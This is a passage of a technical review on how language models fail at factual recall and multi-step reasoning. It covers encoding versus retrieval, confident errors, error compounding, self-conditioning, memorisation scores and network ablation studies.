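A model that gives a wrong answer about a familiar name may still have stored the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested each fact in several ways to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to retrieve. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

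One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored such a fact, they gave it the source text up to the word just before the answer and asked it to continue. Some chat models continue the text without stating the fact, so they also tried replacing the last sentence with a direct question. To test ordinary recall, they asked four differently worded questions without the source text. Two were direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two were reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

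They sampled eight answers to each question $q$ and calculated the share that were right, $g(q) = c_q/(c_q + i_q)$, where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Their definitions of encoding and knowing a fact $f$ are:

$$\text{encodes } f: \; g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in \mathcal{E}_f$$

$$\text{knows } f: \; g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in \mathcal{Q}_f$$

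The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two tasks with the source text, and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ contains the four questions without it. The researchers measured encoding without a chain of thought, so that a model couldn't pass by working the answer out. They measured knowing both with and without one, which sorts facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
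| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with a chain of thought |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without a chain of thought |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with a chain of thought |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with a chain of thought |

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought (26–34% in the paper's more detailed results) and 11–12% with one. Missing facts were a much bigger problem for smaller models. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts in its version with 1 billion weights and 23% in its version with 27 billion. Failed recall caused a larger share of errors in the larger Gemma models.

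The definitions guarantee some gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs only one success to encode a fact but four to know it. Suppose a model passes each encoding task with probability 0.8 and each question with probability 0.93, all independently. It would encode 96% of the facts ($1 - 0.2^2$) but know only 75% of them ($0.93^4$), despite doing better on the questions than on the encoding tasks. In practice, results for the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions probably create a smaller gap than this. Even so, the headline percentages don't measure exactly how much a model has stored but can't retrieve.

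Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts in its weights almost as often as popular ones, but it directly recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

Reversed questions were also harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In a multiple-choice test, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the association in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer in one of them. A model may also reach the right option by ruling out the others, so the multiple-choice results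 only suggest this.

Writing out a chain of thought helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models trained to reason at length, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. For GPT-5, the difference between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine points to two.

The models' correct answers became more consistent, which suggests that these gains did not come from more varied answers giving a model more chances to hit the right one. Working the answer out from other facts is also unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because each question asked for a single fact. Calderon and colleagues argue that the extra text mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A written chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that a model inferred its answer, since the model may have used the text to retrieve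 a stored fact.

Few of these failures were refusals, since less than 5% of responses were non-answers, unverifiable or only partly correct. But the prompts asked for only a short answer, which would make a response such as "I don't know" less likely.

### Confidence when the model has the fact

Calderon and colleagues recorded whether answers were right but not how much probability the model gave them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured both knowledge and certainty in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model each trivia question six times, after showing it three example questions with answers. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was. They left out the remaining questions, which made up fewer than 6% of the total.

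Each model then answered the questions it had always got right a further time, but with a different introduction. Some introductions asked the model to be truthful, some imitated ordinary users, and one described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The models now got between 3% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". The new prompts also contained one example question instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

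Simhi and colleagues sort wrong answers into four categories:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the fact** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here is measured from the model's probabilities or samples, not its wording, so an answer in the "informed hedging" category may be a flat statement.

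The researchers tested their division between present and missing facts by trying to correct the errors through changes to hidden states. Like Hong and colleagues, they pushed the states along the difference between two averages, here from the average for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. This adds no outside facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on facts the models had, but under 8% of those on facts they lacked.

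The difference supports the division, but the division is imprecise. If the second group contained only missing facts, the push should have corrected almost none of those errors, except by lucky guesses. A model that fails six times on a bare question may still have stored the answer, as the work with Wikipedia text suggests. The push also failed to correct most errors in the first group, so such a failure doesn't show that the fact is missing.

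Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token, and another is the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third is semantic entropy, which they calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

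When a model wrongly answered a question it had shown it could answer, its certainty was above the threshold 9% to 43% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and measure. With the introductions that imitated ordinary users, the models wrongly answered about 4–11% of the questions they had shown they could answer. Multiplying the extremes of the two ranges gives confident errors on roughly 0.3% to 5% of those questions.

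The remaining 57% to 91% of these errors were made with low certainty. Many correct answers had low certainty too, so it is also an unreliable sign of error. Methods that withhold uncertain answers let through a far larger share of confident errors than of errors in general.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found similar rates of 10% to 40%. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, about a fifth of Mistral 7B's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5; after tuning, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller 9-billion-weight version.

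Confident errors were also more likely than errors on known facts in general to recur when the prompt changed. The researchers compared two sets of prompts, dividing the number of questions with a confident error under both by the number with one under either. On one dataset, this overlap was 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for equally large random samples of errors on known facts, a difference that chance can't explain. Still, most questions with a confident error under either set of prompts did not have one under both.

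Both papers deliberately exclude cases in which a model has stored a wrong answer and gives it every time. For example, a model that always names the same wrong birthplace for a poet would fail all six initial questions, and *HACK* would count the true birthplace as missing. The 9% to 43% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models state stored falsehoods with high certainty.

### Errors that another wording can fix

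Errors that persist however a question is worded need a different test. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions they had answered wrongly. They asked each question in up to 30 other wordings, with several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks tokens. None of these changes added information about the answer.

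If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no attempt was right and none expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. If at least one of the wrong attempts expressed doubt, they classed the question as expressed uncertainty and did not count it as a hallucination.

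With ten alternative wordings and instructions to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Kim and colleagues then told the model it could say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed. Most of the errors that had looked like fixed false beliefs came from models that could express doubt when the prompt allowed it.

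The size of this shift depends on how the questions are labelled. A single doubtful reply among many attempts moves a question out of the confabulation group, even if the model asserts the false answer in all the others. In ordinary use, a user who asks the question once and doesn't invite the model to express doubt would still see a confident error.

A single correct reply is also enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly in only 17% of the wordings and Llama in 13%, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. More attempts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model had no way to reach the answer.

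Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording when they compared average scores for two styles of question across many facts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because Kim and colleagues looked for any wording that worked on a particular question. If one style helps with Oasis and hurts with the Java Trench, the two styles can have the same average. No single style of question is likely to fix recall, but trying several may recover an individual fact.

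### The signature of a retrieval error

The hypothesis was that lookup errors are confident, repeatable and specific to one item. Confidence has the weakest support. Most of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found on known facts were hesitant, and most of Kim's persistent errors were replaced by some expression of doubt when the prompt invited it. A tester who looked only for confident answers would miss many lookup errors and might also pick up inference errors, since an unsound procedure can produce equally confident answers.

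Evidence that confident errors are repeatable is mixed. They recur more than other errors do, but they often disappear when the prompt begins differently. Repeating exactly the same prompt will therefore make an error look more stable than it is.

There is better evidence that errors are specific, although "one item" may be the wrong unit. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so the failures depended heavily on the individual model. An error can affect only part of a fact, as when a model answers a direct question correctly but fails on the reversed one. It may also affect several facts about the same person, because the model's familiarity is with the name. A model that recognises a poet but has stored little about her could give a false birthplace, publisher and date of death.

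A retrieval error is better described as a plausible answer of the right type, about a name the model recognises, that is often true of something closely related. Such errors are most likely with rare facts and reversed questions. The model's hidden states sometimes contain a warning even when its output does not. In another Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is normally active on text about undisclosed or unknown information and that helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

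To find the cause of a wrong answer, a tester can ask the question in about ten other wordings, the number at which Kim's labels became fairly stable, and allow "I don't know" as a reply. If one wording repeatedly gives the right answer, the fact is in the model and the original prompt failed to retrieve it. If none does, the tester can supply the text that normally precedes the fact, or let the model write a chain of thought. If the preceding text leads to the right answer without giving it away, that suggests the fact is stored but hard to retrieve. If everything fails, the model may lack the fact or may have stored a false one, and the tester can't tell which from these tests.

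## How errors arise and spread in multi-step reasoning

A model has one main chance to go wrong when it answers a factual question, but 50 when it works through a problem in 50 steps. Each mistake can also affect the steps after it, so long derivations can fail even when the model almost never gets any given step wrong.

### Compounding

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$, and the length it can complete with success rate $s$ is

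$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. When per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can manage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

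The formula also gives the accuracy per step needed to reach a given success rate on a long task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. The model produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer, or 62%, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs gave no answer because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers abandoned a development run. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to 99.2%.

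### Earlier mistakes in the context

Real models don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to find its number in the prompt and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the facts and the procedure, so the model didn't have to recall facts or plan. Five of the seven models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

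The models were almost perfect at finding numbers alone or adding pairs of numbers alone. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to find the numbers. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of a changing value.

A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This separates new mistakes from inherited ones. New mistakes became more common as the task went on.

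To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even after a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect, in which a model's earlier mistakes make it more likely to make new ones, self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with another. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

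Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its earlier output contains mistakes, is different from error propagation, in which an earlier mistake spoils a later step even if the model carries that step out perfectly. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, separated the two with a task in which models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the input, so errors cannot propagate from one answer letter to another. When the researchers corrupted earlier letters of the answer, the models still made more mistakes on later ones. Corrupting correct letters reduced accuracy more than fixing wrong ones improved it. The share of errors in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in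 the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that loss came within the first 67 letters.

Across more than 50 models and six tasks, the same researchers found that when 15% of the answer so far was wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. That figure overstates the effect of earlier errors, because a weak model or a hard problem produces mistakes both early and late. The edited DNA sequences are better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

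Training models to reason at length seems to prevent self-conditioning, at least on the running-total task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning makes a model aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or because the software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Simply asking Gemma 3 models to write a chain of thought did not help.

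Showing a model only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. For example, when Pai and Xian deleted gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from its context, the model could no longer complete the MD5 calculation. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a task into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did.

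A single value of $p$ can also hide large differences between parts of a task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process 400 records in a row. For each, it had to update a count, add two numbers and report whether the record had appeared before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its error rate in recognising repeats was about six times as high after step 200 as before, partly because only the later records included repeats from far back. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, but its addition showed no clear effect. It seldom recovered from a miscount, and when Serval raised a count by ten, later counts stayed ten too high.

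In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers models could add in one reply with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. Newer models can still lose accuracy on longer tasks, though the 2025 results don't describe their limits. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of its scores on short sequences. Its scores fell least when it used the coding tool Codex CLI.

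### Bias and variance

Compounding describes how often a derivation fails, but not whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the differences between its answers on repeated attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, over a set of questions $q_i$:

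$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means the model gives the same answers every time, and a value near 1 means nearly all its error comes from inconsistency. For multiple-choice questions, one version of the measure treats each answer as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and uses the squared distance between that list and the list for the correct answer. The table applies this version to four imaginary models on a question with options A to D, where A is correct.

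| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model has the highest score, although it makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. The second model is never right and its mistakes are spread as widely as possible, yet its score is much lower. Error-incoherence therefore depends heavily on how often a model alternates between right and wrong answers, and is a poor measure of whether the wrong answers differ from one another.

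Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Accuracy was lower on those questions, so the higher incoherence was not simply a result of the models being usually right.

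Longer reasoning may go with inconsistency because harder questions cause both. To reduce the effect of difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more inconsistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, and we could infer little from it about the models.

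The researchers' other results suggest that length isn't the whole cause. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore partly reflect the model's uncertainty, rather than cause its answers to vary.

A more controlled experiment used small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with each step, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. But these models always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

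*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why longer reasoning might become less reliable. It treats each step as a noisy correction to the current answer. If all corrections have equal weight, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

$$E(N) = b_0 r^N + v\,\frac{1-r^N}{1-r} + \Delta(N)$$

Here $b_0$ is the initial squared bias, $r$ is the fraction of it that remains after each step, $v$ is the noise each step adds, and $\Delta(N)$ is extra noise from steps that address the wrong sub-question. The paper predicts that error falls at first as steps remove bias, then rises as noise builds up. In this equal-weight case, however, the sum of the first two terms only rises or only falls, because later corrections also shrink earlier noise. Error can start rising after a fall only if $\Delta(N)$ grows, meaning the model keeps addressing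 the wrong sub-questions.

More capable models aren't always more consistent. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with almost no error can still be highly incoherent, because error-incoherence is a share of whatever error remains.

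### Are inference errors scattered?

Hägele and colleagues provide only indirect support for the hypothesis that lookup errors repeat while inference errors vary, because they did not separate the two kinds of error. Questions with short reasoning may involve more recall, but they may also just be easier. A direct test would compare the two kinds of error on questions of similar difficulty, using the same model and the same number of attempts.

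In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) examined whether wrong answers agree. They sampled 20 answers to each question from MMLU-Pro and GPQA and kept the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. They then measured what share of the wrong samples for each question gave the most common wrong answer. This share was well above what it would be if wrong answers were spread evenly, and on many questions it was 100%. It was higher in larger models and in models designed for reasoning.

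Studying only questions where a wrong answer won the vote among a model's sampled answers exaggerates how much its errors agree. A wrong answer has to be common to win, so questions with widely scattered errors are less likely to be included. Still, an error that wins a vote is often one the model makes repeatedly, and sampling more answers may only reinforce it.

Reasoning can also fail to correct a wrong first answer. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then for an answer with a full chain of thought. Of the questions the model first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning on 26% in MMLU-Pro and 62% in MuSR, a test based on short stories. Some matches would occur by chance, especially on questions with few options. The model may have retrieved the first answer and then generated reasoning to support it, or it may have misread the question in the same way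 twice.

The MD5 runs contain a clearer case of a repeated procedural mistake. In seven long runs, gpt-oss-120b skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64-round calculation, which it never did in a successful run. Pai and Xian varied the input text and avoided well-known examples, so a stored answer probably doesn't explain the mistake. The model seems to lose its place at a particular point in the procedure.

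By contrast, *DecompSR* (2025) found little agreement between different models' wrong answers to spatial puzzles. As the puzzles required more steps, ordinary language models increasingly seemed to guess, while reasoning models began to abstain. Abstaining is a visible failure, which fits the common expectation. But disagreement between models doesn't show that any one model's mistakes vary, and models rarely abstained on the linguistics puzzles with missing evidence.

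Errors in long answers are often hard to detect from the model's confidence. In the study that included the DNA task, when a correct item was compared with a wrong item from the same answer, many models gave the correct one higher confidence only 45–70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Confidence was more informative for whole lines than for single items. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made confidence a poorer guide to which parts were wrong.

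The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. On hard problems that require long reasoning, a model is often right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a second attempt can expose a mistake. But two wrong attempts may well give the same answer. Lookup errors also differ less from reasoning errors than they first seem to, since many confident lookup errors disappear when the prompt changes.

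### A bad retrieval inside a derivation

Some errors involve both recall and reasoning. If a model works out how many years apart two composers were born but recalls one of the dates wrongly, its answer will be wrong even if it subtracts correctly. If it recalls the same wrong date every time, the final error will be as repeatable as any other false memory, even though the model inferred the answer.

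The retrieved item can also be a familiar phrase instead of a fact. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hunter who killed ten wolves and 15 cougars yesterday. Today he killed three fewer cougars than yesterday and three times as many wolves as cougars, which makes 12 cougars and 36 wolves. The model calculated today's wolves as 3 × 3 = 9, then added everything correctly and got a total of 46 animals over the two days instead of 73.

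To look for memorised patterns behind such mistakes, the researchers developed a method called STIM. At each token, it takes the 20 tokens that the model ranked as most likely and compares their probabilities with how common they are in similar contexts in the training data:

$$\text{STIM}_c(x) = \rho\big(\{P(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f(c, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20}\big)$$

$P(x_i)$ is the model's probability for candidate $x_i$, $f(c, x_i)$ is how often that candidate occurs with context $c$ in the training data, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that the model favours whatever is most common in that context. STIM calculates the score for three contexts:

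- **Local:** the words immediately before the token, using the longest sequence that also precedes it somewhere in the training data.
- **Mid-range:** the five most influential tokens in the part of the answer the model has already written.
- **Long-range:** the five most influential tokens in the prompt.

A token's overall memorisation score is the highest of its local, mid-range and long-range memorisation scores. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit's name was "appearing 5 times". The token "5" scored 0.81 for local, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, so the model may have completed a familiar phrase instead of using its count.

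Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is publicly searchable, on word problems, formulas, counting and capitalisation. They also tested it on less familiar versions of each task, made for example by rewriting the numbers in binary. With a chain of thought, accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% on the unfamiliar versions. Another model, trained to grade reasoning steps, located the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step.

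The token to which STIM gave the highest memorisation score was wrong in 31.2% of the faulty steps, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. STIM did best on word problems, at 45.5% against 15.8%, and worst on capitalisation, at 17.2% against 10.0%. Across all tasks, the three highest-scoring tokens included a wrong one 56.6% of the time, against 38.4% by chance. The scores can therefore narrow the search for an error, but the highest-scoring tokens often don't include a wrong one.

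The paper also attributes up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorisation, because the local score was the highest of the three for those tokens. The 67% figure is for ordinary word problems, and the share ranged from 44% to 66% across the other tasks and versions. The method assigns each token to its highest-scoring source even if all its scores are low, so these figures don't show that memorisation caused the errors. A model could also favour a common token for other reasons, and the researchers did not intervene to test the cause.

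A high memorisation score doesn't reliably signal an error, because memorised patterns can also help. Correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones on the ordinary tasks, but faulty steps had higher scores on the unfamiliar versions. STIM also searches only within steps that another model has already judged faulty, and it needs access to the training data, which most developers don't publish. These limits make it more useful, for now, for studying past mistakes than for catching new ones.

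## What removing parts of a network breaks

Li and colleagues' method couldn't show whether memorisation had caused an error. Damage tests give more direct evidence of cause, because they remove part of a network and measure which tasks it then does worse. If lookup and inference rely on different parts, removing one of those parts should impair one ability more than the other.

Removing parts of a network can also test the expectation that lookup fails abruptly while inference gets worse gradually. The results conflict, largely because researchers removed different things.

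### How to run a damage test

In a damage test, the tester chooses one part of the network to remove, leaves the rest intact, and measures the loss of accuracy. Pruning and quantisation, which shrink a model by deleting or rounding its weights, also do damage, but only as a side effect.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, switched off more and more of a network's units and measured accuracy as they went. They repeated this with ten random orders, since any one order might remove an important unit early. Plotting accuracy against the number of missing units gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the network kept its accuracy as units were removed.

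Removing only a small share of units can be misleading, especially if the network was trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues found that such networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels did much worse than the others. If the networks were trained with 30% dropout, a test that removed only 20% of units would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

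The tester must also choose a value to replace a removed unit's activity. Zero is a common choice. In these image networks, using the unit's average activity did more harm than using zero, even though the average is closer to what the rest of the network normally receives. Two studies that use different replacement values may therefore disagree about how important the same part is.

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so a targeted removal needs to be compared with a random one of the same size. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they searched for the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on it. Removing the five most important units cut that accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average,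 and removing ten cut it by more than 40. Removing units at random made almost no difference.

Finally, the tester should score each task separately, because an average can hide severe damage. When Zhou and colleagues removed one unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall figure barely changed because it averaged results across 365 kinds of place.

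To compare tasks that differ in difficulty, researchers often report retention, the share of the original accuracy that is left:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the damage}}{\text{accuracy before the damage}}$$

Retention can look high even when a model has lost an ability. If a model scores 76% on true-or-false questions and damage reduces it to guessing, it will still score about 50%, so its retention will be 66%. On questions with free-form answers, the same loss would bring retention close to zero. A tester therefore needs to know what score guessing would produce on each task.

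### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues used this method to compare memorisation with learning a general pattern. They trained image networks on three standard datasets after shuffling some or all of the labels. Like the random data that Arpit and colleagues used, shuffled labels force a network to memorise. All the networks started the tests with nearly perfect accuracy on their training images.

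The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed, and they were more sensitive to random noise in their units. The rate of loss did not always match the share of shuffled labels, but the difference between networks trained on true labels and those trained on corrupted labels was clear.

The researchers then trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled images. The five that did best on new images withstood damage better than the five that did worst, so the effect doesn't depend on artificial labels. They reasoned that a memoriser has more to store and must use more of its capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

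These results support the common expectation that lookup is more brittle than a learned rule. They are also consistent with Hopfield's finding that a pure memory can degrade gradually as it loses connections, because that gradual decline can still be faster than a rule's. Hopfield had no rule-learning network to compare his memory with.

In a reply, *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) showed that the result depends on removing units at random. They studied networks whose units output zero unless their input is positive. The networks that had memorised more did worse when they removed units at random, as before, but this pattern did not hold when they instead removed the most important directions in each layer's activity.

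They found these directions in two ways. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which activity varies most. Non-negative matrix factorisation rebuilds the activity from a few patterns that can be added together but never subtracted. If $A_i$ is the activity at layer $i$ and $\tilde{A}_k$ is its approximation from $k$ such directions, the next layer receives only what the approximation leaves out:

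$$A_{i+1} = \max\big((A_i - \tilde{A}_k)\,W_{i+1},\ 0\big)$$

$W_{i+1}$ contains the next layer's weights. The networks that had not been forced to memorise were the most vulnerable to this damage. Collins and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the approximation and removing the rest. In the deeper layers, the memorising networks lost more accuracy in this test, so they seem to need more directions.

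Both results can hold. Suppose a network has 100 directions and its rule relies on five. Removing ten at random misses all five 58% of the time, but removing the ten most important destroys the rule. A memoriser may spread its items over nearly all 100, so removing any ten damages some items but never destroys them all. Adder B's carry rule is an extreme case of a part that many answers depend on.

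Random removal is also a weaker way to detect memorisation. Among 96 networks trained on real labels, those that kept their accuracy when reduced to a few non-negative patterns tended to make fewer errors on new images. That correlation was −0.82, compared with −0.61 for random removal. Neither study tested language models. The "rule" an image classifier learns is a visual pattern shared across images, and applying it involves no chain of separate reasoning steps.

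### Removing directions that few examples use

Merullo and colleagues edited a language model more selectively. They deleted directions in the weights that matter to few examples, on the theory that recitation depends on them, without specifying which passages to remove.

The researchers looked for them by measuring curvature. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model predicts text badly. Curvature in a given direction is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move that way. Earlier work had found high curvature around memorised examples, so a small change to the relevant weights could ruin the model's prediction for such an example.

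Averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Imagine 1,000 examples and two directions in the weights. The first direction has a curvature of 1 for every example, so its average is 1. The second has a curvature of 100 for one memorised example and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. The second direction is a hundred times sharper than the first for the memorised example but ten times flatter on average. Merullo and colleagues could therefore use low average curvature as a sign that few examples use a direction.

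A full calculation would need a number for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large model. They used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be the vector that enters it and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, which measures how small changes in that output would affect the loss. Then

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

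$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is used in place of the average curvature, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which combines two small matrices into a very large one. The approximation saves a great deal of computation by averaging inputs and gradients separately, though they may be related in a real network.

The researchers then split $A$ into input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and $G$ into output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. $\mu_j$ is large if inputs often point along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ is large if the loss is often sensitive to $u_i$. Each pair of directions has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which is high only if the model uses the pair often and the pair affects the predictions.

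The edit ranks all the pairs by this product, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. If $S$ is the set of pairs it keeps, the new matrix is

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top$$

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a smaller version of the model that Li and colleagues tested. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens, kept 60% of it and edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. In each, they changed only the gate and up projections, two of the three weight matrices in the part that processes each token position separately.

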